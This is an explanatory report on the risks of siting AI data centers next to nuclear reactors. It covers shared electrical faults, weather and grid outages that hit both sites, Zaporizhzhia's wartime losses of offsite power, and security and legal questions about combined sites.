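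Distance does less to prevent electrical failures than to reduce the risk from explosions. *A Framework for Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Nuclear Power Plants* (Marchetti, Wismer and Groth, 2026) modeled a 30 MW hydrogen plant connected to a site with four small reactors, running 100,000 simulations at each of several distances from 10 to 250 meters. The added core damage frequency stayed below one in a million per year at every distance. The contribution from explosions fell as the distance grew, but the contribution from electrical faults did not change because the same line still connected the two plants.

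In the model, an electrical fault damages the reactors' turbine only if three identical breakers all fail to stop it. As with the relays that disconnect a data center, a shared defect or wrong setting would make all three much more likely to fail together. The hydrogen plant was also far smaller than the data centers companies want to connect, and the reactors were of an advanced type that no one operates commercially. The result is encouraging about fires and explosions, but it can't show that a 480 MW connection to an existing plant is equally safe.

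### When one event affects both sites

Storms, floods and grid failures can reach both facilities directly, without spreading from one to the other, so barriers between the sites provide little protection. Engineers call these shared causes. A risk calculation that treats the two facilities' failures as independent can badly underestimate the chance that both fail together.

Treating failures at neighboring facilities as independent can greatly understate how often they happen together, as nuclear plants with several reactors show. According to Johnson and Ma's 2024 report, six incidents between 2009 and 2023 each caused more than one reactor at a US site to lose offsite power. These incidents accounted for 13 of the 43 losses of offsite power at individual reactors. The United States has had about 35 sites with more than one reactor, so that is roughly one such incident per site every 90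 years. If the losses were independent, two reactors at the same site would lose offsite power on the same day less than once in 100,000 years.

Weather caused a third of the losses from 2009 to 2023, up from 16% in the previous 22 years. Tornadoes, lightning and hurricanes were the main causes. Weather-related losses lasted more than 44 hours on average, compared with less than four hours for losses that started in the wider grid.

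The diesel that Eachus reported at Amazon's Susquehanna campus would run a 480 MW data center for about 38 hours, less than those 44 hours. A US nuclear plant typically keeps about a week's fuel for its emergency generators, but after a long outage both sites could need tanker trucks on the same damaged roads. The companies should agree in advance that the reactor's deliveries come first.

Grid failures can affect even more plants. In 2003, the year of the large blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada, operating US reactors lost offsite power 12 times. No other year between 1988 and 2022 had more than seven losses. A blackout of that size would also leave data centers across the region running on their own generators, whether or not they were next to a reactor.

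A flood or wildfire could damage both sites and the lines that serve them. The plant must meet NRC requirements for protection against severe floods, but those requirements don't cover the data center's generators. A flood might therefore leave the reactor safe but the data center unable to use the reactor's power.

Some nuclear plants have to reduce their output when a heat wave or drought makes the river they use for cooling too warm, and on the same days a data center needs more electricity for cooling. Talbot and colleagues think the two facilities could use less water by planning together. Marchetti and Groth consider using steam from the nuclear plant to drive the data center's cooling equipment. This could save electricity, but when the reactor stopped, the data center could lose power and cooling together. Its backup generators would then have to run a second cooling system as well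 as the computers.

### Losing offsite power in a war

Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, Europe's largest nuclear plant, has relied on emergency power far more often than a US plant would be expected to. Russian forces seized it in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026). Its six reactors no longer generate electricity, but the plant still needs power to cool its fuel.

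In late November 2026, Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant had to use its emergency generators for the 28th time since the war began, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, was trying to arrange a ninth local ceasefire so that crews could repair the power line. The IAEA confirmed that the plant had last lost external power on November 8, according to The Moscow Times' *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant Relying on Generators Again After Losing Internal Power Supply* (2026).

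The Zaporizhzhia plant's 28 losses of external power in less than five years average about six a year, roughly 250 times the US rate for one operating reactor. The US rate is based on storms, equipment failures and mistakes, so it is of little use for predicting losses in a war. Repairs can also take much longer when crews need a ceasefire to reach the line. The longest loss lasted a month, from September 23 to October 23, 2025, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua (*Запорізька АЕС втратила зовнішнє живлення та працює на дизель-генераторах*, 2026). During a loss that long, diesel deliveries matter as much as the generators. After the November 8 loss, the IAEA called for larger fuel stocks at the plant.

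None of these losses of offsite power at Zaporizhzhia is known to have damaged reactor fuel, which is good evidence that emergency power can work repeatedly under very bad conditions. But all six reactors are in cold shutdown, so their fuel produces much less heat than it would soon after a trip, and operators would have more time to respond if the generators failed. A reactor that had been supplying a data center until the attack would be in more danger. Zaporizhzhia has no known data center beside it, so its record is evidence about offsite power, not co-location.

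### Whether a combined site is a more valuable target

A combined site could be a more attractive target than either facility alone, because one attack could threaten a reactor, a region's electricity and a large amount of AI computing. This is plausible, but how much it matters depends on what the attackers want. A group interested only in stopping computers might prefer a data center without nuclear guards next door. A group that wants to frighten the public already has a reason to choose a nuclear plant, and the data center may add little to it.

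An attack on a data center could affect a reactor next door by damaging electrical equipment they share, even if the attacker had no interest in the plant. People have planned attacks on data centers. In 2021 a federal court in Texas sentenced Seth Pendley to ten years in prison for plotting to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia, which was not beside a reactor. The FBI arrested him after an undercover operation, before he could harm anyone.

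The core damage formula is a poor tool for this question because nobody has a reliable estimate of how often deliberate attacks would occur. The NRC instead relies on its design basis threat, which it sets for power reactors in general. So a plant would not automatically have to prepare for stronger attackers if a valuable data center opened next door.

In a war, the data center's purpose could also affect the plant's legal protection. Article 56 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations that could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. This special protection ends only if a station supplies power in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and attacking it is the only feasible way to stop that support. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but many other countries have.

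A nuclear plant with a dedicated line to a data center doing military work would support the military more directly than one selling power to a public grid. The Energy Department's plan to designate some AI data centers as critical defense facilities could strengthen the claim that they serve a military purpose. An attacker would still have trouble showing that attacking the plant was the only way to stop the supply. Countries that want to keep their reactors clearly civilian could avoid the argument by supplying military data centers through the public grid.
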